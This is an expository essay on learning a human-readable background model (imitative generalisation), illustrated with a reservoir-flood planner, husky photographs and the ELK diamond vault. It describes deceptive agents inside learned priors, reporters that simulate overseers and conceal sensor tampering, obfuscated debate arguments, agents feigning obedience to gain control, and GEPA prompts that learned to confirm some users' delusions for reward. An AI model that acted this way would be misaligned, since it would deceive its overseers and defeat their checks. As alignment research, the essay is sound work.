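The search is the procedure's weak point. An optimiser can calculate which small change to each weight would improve a neural network, but there is no equally direct calculation for improving a page of text. Christiano and Barnes suggest that a model could learn to guide the search by imitating people who demonstrate how to propose and revise a Z. To compete with ordinary training, the whole process has to be nearly as easy as fitting one network to D, and Christiano admitted that it looks harder. Barnes told AXRP that they had no version that seemed likely to work, only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing.

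### The Bayesian reading

The objective is Bayes's rule, with the labour divided between people and a computer. If the answers in D are independent of one another once Z is fixed, then

P(z | D) = P(z) · Π P(y | x, z) / P(D)

where the product runs over the records. P(D) is the same for every z, so the most probable z is also the one with the largest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). People supply the prior and the likelihoods, and the computer combines them over more records than anyone could read. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition written for the SERI MATS research training programme, describes the result as the background model that a person would consider most probable after updating on the entire dataset.

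A planner needs more than the most probable model, which is why Z can itself express uncertainty. It might give the river's rise per 10 mm of rain as anywhere from 5 to 15 cm. The prior term in the objective then becomes a penalty for departing from people's initial beliefs. If those beliefs give hypothesis h a probability p(h), and Z gives it q(h), the term is

−KL(q ‖ p) = −Σ_h q(h) log( q(h) / p(h) )

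The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the fit to the data is the average of log P(D | h) over the hypotheses, weighted by q. The total is then highest when q(h) is proportional to p(h) · P(D | h), the distribution Bayes's rule prescribes. In an appendix to *Imitative Generalisation*, Barnes points out that with this penalty the method matches a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

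The match depends on how people use an uncertain Z. If they read it and give one blended probability for each question, the result can be very different from Bayes's rule. That is the natural way to use Z, and Christiano writes that the predictions should reflect the uncertainty in it. Suppose people find two hypotheses about the hills, A and B, equally plausible. In 51 of 100 storms, the probability of what happened was 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and in the other 49 it was the reverse. The evidence favours A by 9^51 to 9^49, or 81 to 1, so A should have a probability of nearly 99 per cent. The Z with the best blended score gives A about 51 per cent, because blending treats every storm as if the hills might have changed since the last one. On that assumption, an even mixture predicts these storms much better than either hypothesis alone. The single model that treated ten nights as independent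 made the same mistake.

Keeping several Zs would avoid this. Each Z would get a score on the whole dataset and a weight proportional to e raised to that score. Two Zs with scores of −500 and −501 would get weights of 73 and 27 per cent. The planner could then work out what each Z implies about ten nights in a row before averaging the results. If two Zs differed by 10 points, the lower-scoring one would get a weight of only about 1 in 22,000, so several Zs would keep substantial weight only if their scores were close. Their predictions about new storms could still differ a great deal.

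This would extend the published procedure, which ends with one Z, and every additional Z would need its own human predictions on D*. Barnes told AXRP that the method is meant to find the best distribution, not a point estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* objects that every attempt to spell out the details still seems to produce a point estimate, the single most probable Z.

### The husky and the snow

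Barnes uses an example about dogs to explain what the human prior adds. A company has photographs labelled by breed and wants to label a new set. Its workers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new set stand on grass. Z is a guide for the workers. One candidate for Z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another has the rule that workers write "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white.

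Both guides work on the labelled photographs, and an ordinary network has no particular reason to favour the first. The workers do, because they know that the name of a breed refers to the dog and not to the ground under it. With invented scores in natural logarithms, the comparison might look like this:

| Guide | Prior | Fit if equal | Total | Fit if snow does better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
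| Wolf-like dog | −10 | −40 | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| Snow in the picture | −20 | −40 | −60 | −25 | −45 |

If the two guides fit equally well, the wolf-like dog guide scores 10 points higher because of its prior. In the last two columns, the snow rule fits better by 0.5 points on each of 30 photographs, or 15 points in total. This could happen if the dogs are far away or half hidden, so that workers with the first guide give "husky" a probability of 0.55 while those who look for snow give it 0.91. The snow rule then scores 5 points higher overall, and the workers will mislabel the huskies on grass.

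More photographs of the same kind would make this worse, because the prior counts once and every photograph adds to the fit. With 300 of them, the snow rule would gain 150 points. The human prior can break ties and outweigh a modest advantage in fit, but it can't correct for a large dataset in which the wrong rule predicts the labels better. A third guide, which describes the dog and adds that people often photograph huskies in snow, could solve this if the search found it. If the workers gave it a prior of −13 and it fitted as well as the snow rule, its total would be −38, higher than the other two, and it would still work on grass.

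Errors in the data make the problem more serious. Barnes explained on AXRP that an honest model of the world gets an item wrong when its label is wrong, whereas an agent that reasons about the training process can predict the faulty label, so every mistake in the data favours the agent. If the reservoir's gauge stuck at 2 metres during each past flood, a Z about the gauge alone would fit the data better than a Z about the river alone. The operators would need the search to find a Z that covers both the river's behaviour and the gauge's fault.

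Another candidate Z tells people to copy the output of a particular large neural network. It fits D very well but is useless, because people who follow it still have to trust the network on new questions. The human prior has to penalize this Z heavily. Barnes also wants a Z that shows people the structure inside the network, if any can be extracted, to score higher than one that treats the network as a black box. This would require a way to put a network's knowledge into a form that people can use, which may not exist.

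### A Z too long to read

A person with a few pages of notes will not forecast as well as a network fitted to all of D. Christiano therefore allows Z to be far larger, perhaps a library of facts and rules of thumb, or a text trillions of words long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words.

Amplification makes a Z of this size usable. To work out what Z implies about a 60 mm storm with the lower gate open, the overseer can have one helper find what the library contains on wet soil, another look up the flow through the gate, and a third combine the two. Christiano also considers debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Both models would take everything in Z as true and cite short passages from it, so the judge would only need to understand those passages. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this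 to a person answering each question after a few hours on Wikipedia. The answers would go well beyond what the person knew beforehand but would still rest on human judgement.

A model, Mz, can represent the library without anyone writing it out, by returning the i-th word when given the number i. Christiano doubted that plain text in this form would work, and he preferred a tree in which each complex object relates to slightly simpler ones until the pieces are short enough to read. If every entry leads to ten simpler ones, a reader can reach any of a trillion passages in twelve steps, and Mz has to expand only one entry at each step.

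This makes the search harder, because the likelihood model can't take the whole of Mz as an input. Christiano suggested giving Mz, the prior model and the likelihood model a short list of numbers, z, which the optimiser would adjust. Mz would learn, by iterated amplification, to turn each list into a library that an amplified person might have proposed. The search would end with a compact code, z*, and the readable background model would exist only as Mz's answers to questions. About a year later, Christiano had moved away from this idea and expected Z to resemble the structure of a network fitted to the data.

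### Judging the plausibility of a whole library

A few relevant passages may be enough for one forecast, but the prior term requires a judgement about the entire library, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers much harder. Read literally, the prior probability of Z is the probability that everything in it is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements and people are 99 per cent sure of each. If the statements are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, about one in 23,000. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99 per cent. In log terms, the prior is about −10 in the first case and −0.01 in the second, a difference as large as the one between the two husky guides. A single statement that is certainly false makes the probability zero.

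To score Z, then, people must know how its statements depend on one another, but they can only consider a few at once. This would be easier if each statement depended on only a handful of others, but *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) argues that this will not hold when a neural network produces the statements. Such networks represent sentences as points in a space, and one can move gradually from one point to another. The first sentence might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The next replaces "large" with "big", a later one describes the dog as a close relative of wolves, and after many steps the sentence is about ripe tomatoes being red. Neighbouring sentences are almost equivalent, while the first and last are unrelated. Every sentence therefore depends on a great many others, with no clear boundary between those and the rest.

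Bowman and colleagues had already produced chains of this kind with a real language model. Some of these chains went from a sentence to its opposite, such as from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z counts as true only when all its statements are true, one such pair makes its probability zero. Irving suggests giving each statement its own probability, which would deal with flat contradictions but complicate the calculation further.

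He also considered estimating the probability of the whole from small groups of statements, such as all groups of two or three. The die example in *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows that this can fail. It uses three statements about the roll of a four-sided die: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, but all three never are. If the third statement is instead "it is 1 or 4", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. Someone who sees only the pairs cannot tell the two cases apart. In the first case, a dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence for a conclusion whose probability is zero. Similar examples exist for groups of any size.

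Such a method could still be safe if designers understood its failures well enough. Shah wants a way to block the argument from small groups when a debater knows it doesn't apply, and Irving wants to know how the method fails so that designers can leave a suitable margin. Irving, Shah and Hubinger also imagine a closed loop of statements so long that any one argument covers only part of it, but the right answer depends on how the probabilities combine over the whole loop. Suppose people judge each of 1,000 statements around such a loop to be 1 per cent more probable than the one before. Each comparison looks reasonable, but together they imply that the first statement is about 21,000 times as probable as itself.

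If people are asked only whether a small edit makes Z more or less plausible, they don't have to give an absolute number. But the edit's effect may depend on passages elsewhere in the library, and people would still need to know which ones to look at. A long series of edits could also return to an earlier version of Z, even though people approved every edit. And people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple claims. A defender of the method can reply that no prior better than an amplified person's is available, and that amplified people could adopt a network's implicit prior if they came to think it was better than their own.

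### Whether learning stays on familiar ground

The safety case for the method rests largely on where it uses neural networks. The prior model is meant to judge only Zs like those that people have judged, and the likelihood model is meant to handle only questions like those that people answered in its training data. The last network answers questions from D* after training on a random sample of D*. The method therefore relies on people applying z* to generalize from the old data to the new questions, instead of relying on a network alone.

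One reader asked Christiano whether this merely moved the problem, since the network that predicts people's forecasts also has an implicit prior. He answered that we can draw unlimited samples from D*, and that neural networks do well under those conditions. Another reader pointed out that two networks of different design, trained on the same sample, would still give different outputs on some inputs. Some of what the system concludes must therefore come from the networks and not from people.

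The disagreements might be disastrous even if they were rare, as Kokotajlo's example showed. Hubinger agreed that training on a finite sample can still produce a deceptive model that defects some of the time. Christiano defended the narrower claim that without a method like his, nobody would know whether a given answer about a new storm was good or bad, so adversarial training would have no target. His method is meant to supply that knowledge, leaving only the problem of getting a network to reliably do what people already know is right.

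He also conceded that the questions will change between training and use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* strengthens the objection by arguing that no fixed distribution generates real-world events, and that a model might learn to track time or to recognise when people can no longer modify it. In a planning agent, the questions also depend on the planner. Once it finds an unusual gate schedule that scores well, it will ask about many similar schedules, few of which may have been in the original sample. People would have to keep answering new questions as the plans changed.

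Amplification brings back a related worry, since the helpers that read a large Z are networks too. Christiano's answer was to train them on questions from both D and D*, or to use separate helpers for each, and never to train them on one set and run them on the other. Z could still contain a passage that no helper consults until a new kind of storm arrives. He thought training should reveal such a passage, because the model that judges the plausibility of Z is rewarded for finding needless complexity and so has reason to search everywhere. The search only has to happen somewhere in the implicit tree of subquestions, but that is still a lot to expect of a trained model when Z is a trillion words long.

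### A harmful prior underneath

In a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano gave a further reason to replace the network's prior. He begins with universal priors, which give some weight to every computable way of making predictions. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c · Q(x) for all possible data x. With enough data, two universal priors will therefore agree. But c can be extremely small, so the choice of prior matters a great deal when data is limited.

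Suppose a prior favours short programs, but measures their length in a clumsy language where every character must be written ten times. A program that would otherwise take 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. An interpreter for a better language might take 100 characters, or 1,000 in the clumsy language, and the original program can then be written in another 1,000. Using the interpreter gives a shorter explanation of the data, 2,000 characters in total, which first sets up a better prior and then uses it.

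Christiano thought that intelligent agents could serve as the interpreter. An agent that reasons about which kinds of world are likely can arrive at a much better prior than a prior that picks programs at random, so the simplest good predictor of a large dataset may be an agent trying to predict it. Such an agent may have learned to give whatever answers look best to the people who check them, and would keep doing so on questions nobody can check. Or it may predict well only because this serves some other goal, and stop when predicting well no longer serves that goal. Christiano thought it unclear how serious either danger is in practice, but considered both huge obstacles in theory.

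His preferred remedy was to give the outer system a prior so good that no agent inside it could do better. The safety argument therefore depends partly on competitiveness. If people's judgements of Z are much worse than the prior a network could learn, the better prior still gives an advantage, and the search may select an agent that exploits it.

A commenter named Chantiel doubted that anyone could get to a safe prior from an unsafe one. The prior model is itself a neural network, and it learns people's judgements using the same implicit prior that the method is supposed to replace. If that prior favours agents with harmful aims, one of them could compute the human prior, report it correctly while people are checking, and let a dangerous Z through when it matters. Chantiel thought the network might not be intelligent enough to do this, or people might have good enough tools to inspect what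 it had learned, but didn't trust either possibility. A harmful agent would try to make the learned prior look safe to those tools.

Fresh human judgements provide some protection. If a prior model often rated bad Zs highly, its scores would soon differ from people's judgements of the same Zs, and the fourth step of the procedure would correct it. But the optimiser searches for the Z with the highest total score, so it will tend to find Zs that the prior and likelihood models mistakenly overrate, much as the planner in the unsafe baseline finds mistakes in the reward function. Retraining removes the mistakes that people notice, but an error survives if the people who read the winning Z, or the helpers who read it for them, rate it as plausible as the network did.

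Rohin Shah wrote in his AI alignment newsletter that the scheme gives a system an incentive to generalise as people do, but that the system might still seek power and answer as people would only because that helps it gain power. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees and finds no strong argument to the contrary.

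## Matching and reading what a neural network knows

A background model Z is useful to the reservoir's operators only if it forecasts floods about as well as a network fitted directly to the forty years of records. Otherwise a competitor who fits the network instead will have the better agent. The operators must also be able to work out what Z implies about a new storm and judge whether Z is plausible. Either demand is easy to meet alone, the first with a network whose weights nobody can read and the second with a page of notes about the valley that predicts badly.

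The demands conflict because a network's accuracy need not come from a few ideas. Suppose simple rules about rain, soil and gates forecast the river's level to within 12 cm on average, and the network gets within 5 cm. If three more rules closed the gap, people could add them to Z. But the network may close it with 70,000 tiny corrections, each of which reduces the average error by a ten-thousandth of a centimetre and applies only to a particular mixture of wind, season and recent rain. Leaving these corrections out of Z makes its forecasts 7 cm worse on average than the network's, but nobody can understand a Z that includes them all.

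### Text, code and annotated networks

Text can describe anything that people can reason about in words. Christiano wrote that if amplification or debate works at all, text is in some sense universal, so restricting Z to text is not a crazy limitation. But the text can be very long. Barnes asks how a blind person could label photographs of dogs from written instructions. They would have to find edges by doing arithmetic on individual pixels, long before they could use a description of an ear. One edge filter that covers nine neighbouring pixels needs about nine million multiplications for a one-megapixel photograph. At ten seconds each, these would take nearly three years, and an image network applies dozens of such filters in its first layer alone. Helpers could share the arithmetic, but the person directing them would still not know why the answer was "husky".

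Barnes would add diagrams for sighted workers. She sees no obvious equivalent for protein folding, where people have no natural ability to recognize the patterns, and she considers this a bigger problem than the length of the text or the difficulty of searching over it. People can at least check text directly, by reading a passage, assuming it is true and seeing what follows.

Program code is more exact. A model of the river might contain this line:

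level[t+1] = level[t] + a · rain[t−3] + b · gate[t] − c · (level[t] − base)

The river rises with the rain from three hours earlier and the water the gate lets through, then falls back towards its base level. A computer can run this formula on all 350,000 records in seconds, and an ordinary optimiser can fit a, b and c. The formula's structure, such as the three-hour delay, still needs a search that tries whole changes, as text does. Language models can propose such changes.

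Code also saves people most of their work, because a program can calculate how probable each answer is and they only have to judge whether the program is plausible. But this removes a safeguard. When people make the predictions themselves, a passage they can't use adds nothing to the score, whereas parts of a program count fully toward the score even if nobody understands them. Every neural network is also a program, so allowing code brings back the Z that merely tells people to copy a network's output, in the form of a few lines that load a billion unexplained numbers.

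Names in a program can be misleading too. Suppose a variable called water_level holds the gauge reading instead of the actual water level. The two match throughout the records, so the mistake doesn't show. To check, the operators could make the simulated gauge stick at 2 metres while simulated rain keeps falling. If water_level also stays at 2 metres, the name is wrong. But this kind of test catches a wrong name only if somebody thinks to simulate a fault that exposes it.

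Barnes also describes a Z that consists of a neural network and notes on what its parts do. One note might label neuron 327 as a detector of dogs' ears, and another might label the output neuron as the husky detector. An optimiser adjusts the weights and the notes together. It can start from a network already trained on D in the ordinary way, so the useful features are there from the beginning. People take the notes as true, run the network on a new photograph and look at which parts respond. The blind worker no longer needs to know how to find an edge, because the part of the network that does this can remain a labelled black box.

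The labels have to be right, however, and good predictions don't guarantee this. Suppose the output neuron computes

0.1 × ears + 0.1 × coat + 3 × snow

and reports a husky when the total exceeds 1.5. If only huskies stand on snow in the training photographs, a note that describes the neuron as a detector of husky features will fit all of them. A husky on snow scores 3.2. A reader who looks at the structure can see that snow alone scores 3 and that a husky on grass would score only 0.2. Barnes wants the human prior to do this work, by giving a low score to any network whose structure doesn't match its notes. With three inputs that is easy. She does not know what kind of notes would let people understand a large network well enough to use all its knowledge, or even to judge its plausibility.

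This version of Z resembles Microscope AI, a proposal in which researchers train a network, use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and give people that knowledge without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation instead searches directly for something readable. Both require that a readable equivalent of the network exists. Barnes mentions one encouraging case, the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what each significant neuron in several vision networks responds to. The team that built it learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart.

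Christiano came to expect a Z of this kind after moving away from the idea of a vast library. In later replies to a reader, he pointed out that a network's weights are already a compressed version of what can be learned from the data, and that Z has to compete only with the weights. He therefore expected the best Z to be roughly the size of the network's parameters, and thought a competitive Z would have to look quite a lot like the weights. He called this really hard, and perhaps only a reframing of the original problem. Irving also considers weights a likely endpoint.

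A network with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up as much space as 330 million words of English, which would take two and a half years to read without a break. Leading networks are far larger. But Christiano wanted first to solve the case where a person has plenty of time to study a Z of that size, and he expected that extending the solution to people with less time would be straightforward. On this view, understanding the weights is the difficult part, and amplification can deal with the length.

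### Universality

Saying that a network knows the camera is faulty means that the fault affects the network's predictions as it would affect those of someone aware of it. Universality is the hoped-for property that an amplified overseer knows, in this sense, whatever the model knows.

One can express the idea with a third party who hears both of their estimates. Let X be any quantity of interest, h the overseer's estimate of it and m the estimate implicit in the model. The overseer is at least as well informed if

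E[X | h, m] = h

so that someone who has heard h learns nothing more from m. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent and the network's computation implies 60 per cent. If the overseer has already traced the higher figure to a faulty rain sensor, the listener should stay at 5 per cent. If the network has picked up something about the hills that the overseer missed, the listener should move, and the overseer is not universal with respect to that network. Since a network has no list of its beliefs, Christiano's fuller definition has to cover any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it.

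Being able to compute anything is a much weaker property. People who each imitate a single logic gate could together compute the network's 60 per cent without knowing whether the figure was about the river or the gauge. The claim that text is universal is about what a system can compute or express, and does not show that anyone involved understands the result.

Nobody has proved that HCH is universal in the stronger sense, let alone that a trained approximation to it is. The definition gives researchers a goal and shows what would follow from reaching it. Christiano told the same reader that even HCH needs to be competitive to stay aligned, because otherwise some optimising process inside the tree could gain an advantage over the people in it. Three obstacles make it doubtful that people can keep up with a powerful network.

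### Knowledge that no test exposes

The first is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to report information it has but its overseers can't observe. The ELK report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. Its designers add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

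Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's computation and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that. On the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. They differ once the planner finds a way to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

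Waiting may not reveal the truth. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK report, lists the features that make the problem hardest. In one, tampering disconnects the camera and controls from the real vault and attaches them to a convincing simulation, and no later action reveals that anything is wrong.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this worry as a theorem. Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want to ask it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. They can reward it only for what they can observe. Suppose that on all 10,000 training days the developers correctly infer sunshine from warm, dry weather. A reporter that gives its own best guess and one that predicts the developers'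 verdict will both score 10,000 out of 10,000. On a hot, dry day under thick smoke, the first reports no sun and the second reports sun.

Making agents more capable doesn't solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its training objective under every change in its environment. For instance, if the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers check answers against another station, the agent stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements. An agent that simulates the evaluators can also be robustly capable. The theorem is that no training strategy using only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

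This rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often training would produce the dishonest kind. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine a network's internal structure. ARC had informally reached a similar view, suspecting that better data would not be enough and that the training objective would have to depend on how the model works as well as on what it does.

Learning a readable Z avoids part of the problem, since the networks involved only have to imitate people. But if a Z about the river and a Z about the gauge predict the same observations, the choice between them depends only on the human prior.

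### Errors that nobody can locate

Amplification and debate both rely on breaking a long argument into steps that people can judge. But an argument can be wrong even though nobody can show that any particular step is wrong. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

For example, if N is an odd prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't find the factors 3 and 5. The test is also fast for a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, although nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size.

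Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and asserts, of each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and his opponent knows this but not which one it is. If she challenges a range at random, she has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false assertion, and he can then split that range into another 1,000. Reaching a single number would take about 100 rounds, and she would have to guess correctly every time.

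Here she could show the judge the remainder, but she can't do that when her knowledge is in a form the judge can't follow. A network trained on forty years of river records may give a gate schedule a 90 per cent chance of causing a flood. The argument that the schedule is safe divides the valley into 1,000 stretches of channel, each of which appears able to carry the flow. She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who rejects every long argument that meets with this reply will learn very little from debate, but accepting them all would mean approving the dangerous schedule.

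The same thing happens in amplification when someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The tree still returns an answer, and from the top it looks just like a tree that split the question well. Telling the two trees apart may require unpacking the whole tree, which could have billions of members.

### When explaining costs more than predicting

The ELK report has a separate objection to amplification and debate. Christiano and his co-authors considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding until they could recognise even sophisticated tampering. They concluded that amplification, debate and imitative generalisation fail in the worst case even if all their other problems are solved, because fitting a network to data may be a more efficient way to learn about the world than doing science. For example, a later version of AlphaFold, which predicts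 the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

Suppose training the reservoir's predictor takes 100 units of computation, and a method can add at most 10 more and remain competitive. Humans would need 1,000 units to understand everything the predictor has learned, so the operators use their 10 and stop. They still don't know that opening and closing the gate in a certain rhythm shakes the gauge's float loose, which the predictor has learned. They train a reporter on their improved but incomplete picture of the river, and it answers correctly in every case they can check. The planner, searching with the predictor, then finds the rhythm, and the reporter gives the water level as normal.

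The 2022 essay *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is another name for iterated amplification) objects that this shows only that the safe method has a high overhead. It argues that the owner of a diamond isn't racing anyone, and is better off buying a vault that costs five times as much than a cheaper one that loses the diamond. This is a fair point about the diamond, but companies that build powerful AI do compete, which is why Christiano wants the overhead to be small.

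The essay also suggests using amplification or debate to train the system that chooses the actions, instead of adding a reporter to an opaque system. Christiano's planning agent fits this approach, since Z replaces the predictor. A planner that looks ahead using only Z can't aim for a trick with the gauge if Z leaves that trick out, although it could still hit on it by accident. The operators lose whatever else the opaque predictor would have known, which might include how to prevent a flood. The ELK objection then becomes a question of how much accuracy people give up by using only knowledge they can understand. ARC's counterexamples don't answer that question, because they describe possible worlds that ARC says may or may not arise in practice.

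### Experiments with learned instructions

Nobody has run an experiment that combines a human prior, amplified readers and a Z as rich as a trained network. Recent work tests a much smaller idea, in which a system stores what it learns as written instructions instead of changing its weights. Several of these studies use a method called GEPA. A language model, the executor, attempts a set of tasks under some initial instructions, and a reward function scores the attempts. A second model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions. GEPA repeats this process and keeps the versions that perform best. The instructions resemble Z, and the executor resembles the people who apply it, but the score doesn't measure whether people find the instructions plausible.

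This kind of search can make a prompt worse. Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. They attribute the drop to the optimiser diagnosing failures without stating and labelling its guesses, which also makes it impossible to interpret how it reached the final prompt. Their alternative uses separate agents to hypothesise what went wrong and to rewrite the prompt.

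*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closest to learning a predictive model in words. Its agents could obtain information through a designated query channel. GEPA never received the label that marked a case as unsafe, and the agents' observations didn't include it. Even so, the instructions for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and in one program for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, came to include rules for predicting what mattered from visible features of the task. With these rules the agents could succeed on new cases without relying on the channel. Anyone can read the rules and dispute them, which is what the human prior requires. But they are short rules for an artificial task, and they give little idea of how well a model written in words would predict the behavior of rivers or proteins.

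Readable text can also be mere memorisation. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that does jobs on a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of learning and 195 after the next. It contained a general checklist and lessons for individual tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed the phrases that the automatic checker looks for in the output, which is knowledge about how the task is graded, not about how to do it. The second phase added two lessons and 92 lines. At that rate, 1,000 lessons would take 46,000 lines and still teach a reader few general principles. A human prior that penalised such lessons would shorten the prompt, but would probably lower its score on the same tasks. The study also tried a variant of GEPA that changes the agent's code, but that variant produced no valid candidate in the first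 phase.

The most relevant experiment for safety is by Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which stores its strategies in the weights:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint.
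- Conversations with users who held strange beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically.
- Word chains that the model had to build and then criticise. Admitting a flaw could cost it marks.

A large majority of the GEPA prompts that led the executor to exploit the flaw frequently described how to do it. Models that exploited it equally often after reinforcement learning revealed this less consistently in their written reasoning. In the second task, one prompt divided users into sceptics and believers and instructed the executor to debunk the sceptics' suspicions and confirm the believers' suspicions. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

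Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions. The flawed reward generally fell, exploitation became less frequent, and performance improved by the standard the researchers cared about. This is a crude form of human prior, applied after the search instead of during it. Each run produces a single prompt, so a person could read it instead, with a tiny fraction of the work needed to inspect a network.

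Deleting the obvious passage did not always stop the executor from confirming users' delusions. Some prompts still contained a harmless-looking list of jargon, with words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which caused it to continue. Imitative generalisation has some protection against instructions that affect a model in ways a reader would not expect, since people themselves apply Z during the search, and a list of jargon would not lead them to the same predictions. That protection weakens once a network applies Z in their place.

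In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and Biddulph and Carroll think some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. They narrowed the gap by showing the optimiser examples of how a model trained by reinforcement learning behaved, even when the examples left out that model's written reasoning. In effect, this translated part of what was in the weights into English. One reader proposed studying the rest with interpretability tools, adding the findings to the prompt, and repeating.

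## Learning a distribution over utility functions

Even a background model that held everything a network knows about the river would not give the planner an objective. It could forecast that a certain gate schedule keeps the high street dry, strands salmon eggs on a gravel bed and floods a farmer's lower field, but forty years of river records don't show how much each of these outcomes matters. In Christiano's design, people supply this information through the same kind of small judgements that produce the world model.

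### Scoring one plan

In the unsafe baseline, people score predicted camera pictures and gauge readings. In the replacement, the overseer scores the world model's own account of events and can ask about anything in it, including things no sensor would pick up. Suppose the planner proposes a schedule for next week, and the overseer has to score what would happen on a scale from −100 to 100. She might give her helpers these subquestions:

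- What do people gain? (The high street stays dry. With the gates shut, it would flood.)
- Does anyone get hurt? (There is a 1 per cent chance that rising water catches someone at the riverside campsite.)
- What does the water damage? (One field of barley, worth about £40,000.)
- Can the operators see what is happening and step in? (For six hours on Wednesday, the hand controls of the lower gate do not work.)

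Without the last answer she would have given the schedule 40 points. She asks why the controls fail, and learns that the schedule runs the gate's motor so hard that it trips a safety switch. A gentler schedule would leave the river only 2 cm higher. Another helper predicts that the operators would be angry to find this out afterwards. She gives the original schedule −30 points. The predicted pictures alone would have shown a dry street and a working gauge.

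A network, R, then learns to predict such scores directly. If h is the world model's account of what follows from a plan, and s(h) is the score the amplified overseer reaches, training minimises

Σ_h (R(h) − s(h))²

The search may compare 100,000 schedules, far too many for the overseer to deliberate about, so she scores only a sample, mainly schedules the search currently favours.

A network trained in this way learns the average score. If half the overseers give a schedule 60 and the other half give it −60, R gives it 0, the same score it gives a schedule nobody cares about. The average is therefore not enough for a planner that should be careful where people disagree or are unsure.

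### People in control, or a good outcome

The overseer could reward worlds in which people stay in control and can correct mistakes, or worlds that are good in themselves, and her subquestions mix the two. Christiano thought unaided judges would fail to judge either, because they cannot tell real control from its appearance and cannot evaluate a whole world in the far future.

Amplification would replace the vague question about control with many specific ones. If the operators ordered the lower gate shut at noon on Wednesday, would it shut? Would the report on their desk that morning be accurate? Has anyone frightened them out of giving the order? The world model can answer each of these. An agent could still pass these checks by obeying every order the overseer thinks to ask about and ignoring the rest, and it would gain by doing so because whoever really controls the gates can collect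 more points later. The overseer has to think of exceptions as fast as the planner finds them, which she can only be sure of doing if she knows what the planner knows.

Splitting a large outcome into parts makes its goodness easier to judge, but some values depend on the whole outcome. A helper who judges one week in one district may find 10 cm of water in a few cellars acceptable. Only someone who compares all the districts over ten years will notice that the water always goes to the same one. An amplified overseer can ask for that comparison if she thinks of it. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, which is that judging the distant future may take concepts that people don't yet have. Their example is deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value. The score would then have to depend on the conclusions of a deliberation far longer than any overseer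 can carry out.

### Value as the result of a long deliberation

Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing how to work the goal out, instead of stating it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, defining the utility of a world as how good the page's author would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition precise. His definition starts from recordings of one person's brain and specifies a brute-force search for a model that explains them. It then puts the modelled person in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. She can make her surroundings pleasant, create a community of colleagues and think for as long as she needs. At the end she outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. The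 AI's actions can affect the number because she can simulate the AI and reward it for behaving well.

The AI would reason about this program's likely output without anyone ever running it, much as people can guess that a person who reflected for a thousand years would still object to torture. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to compute.

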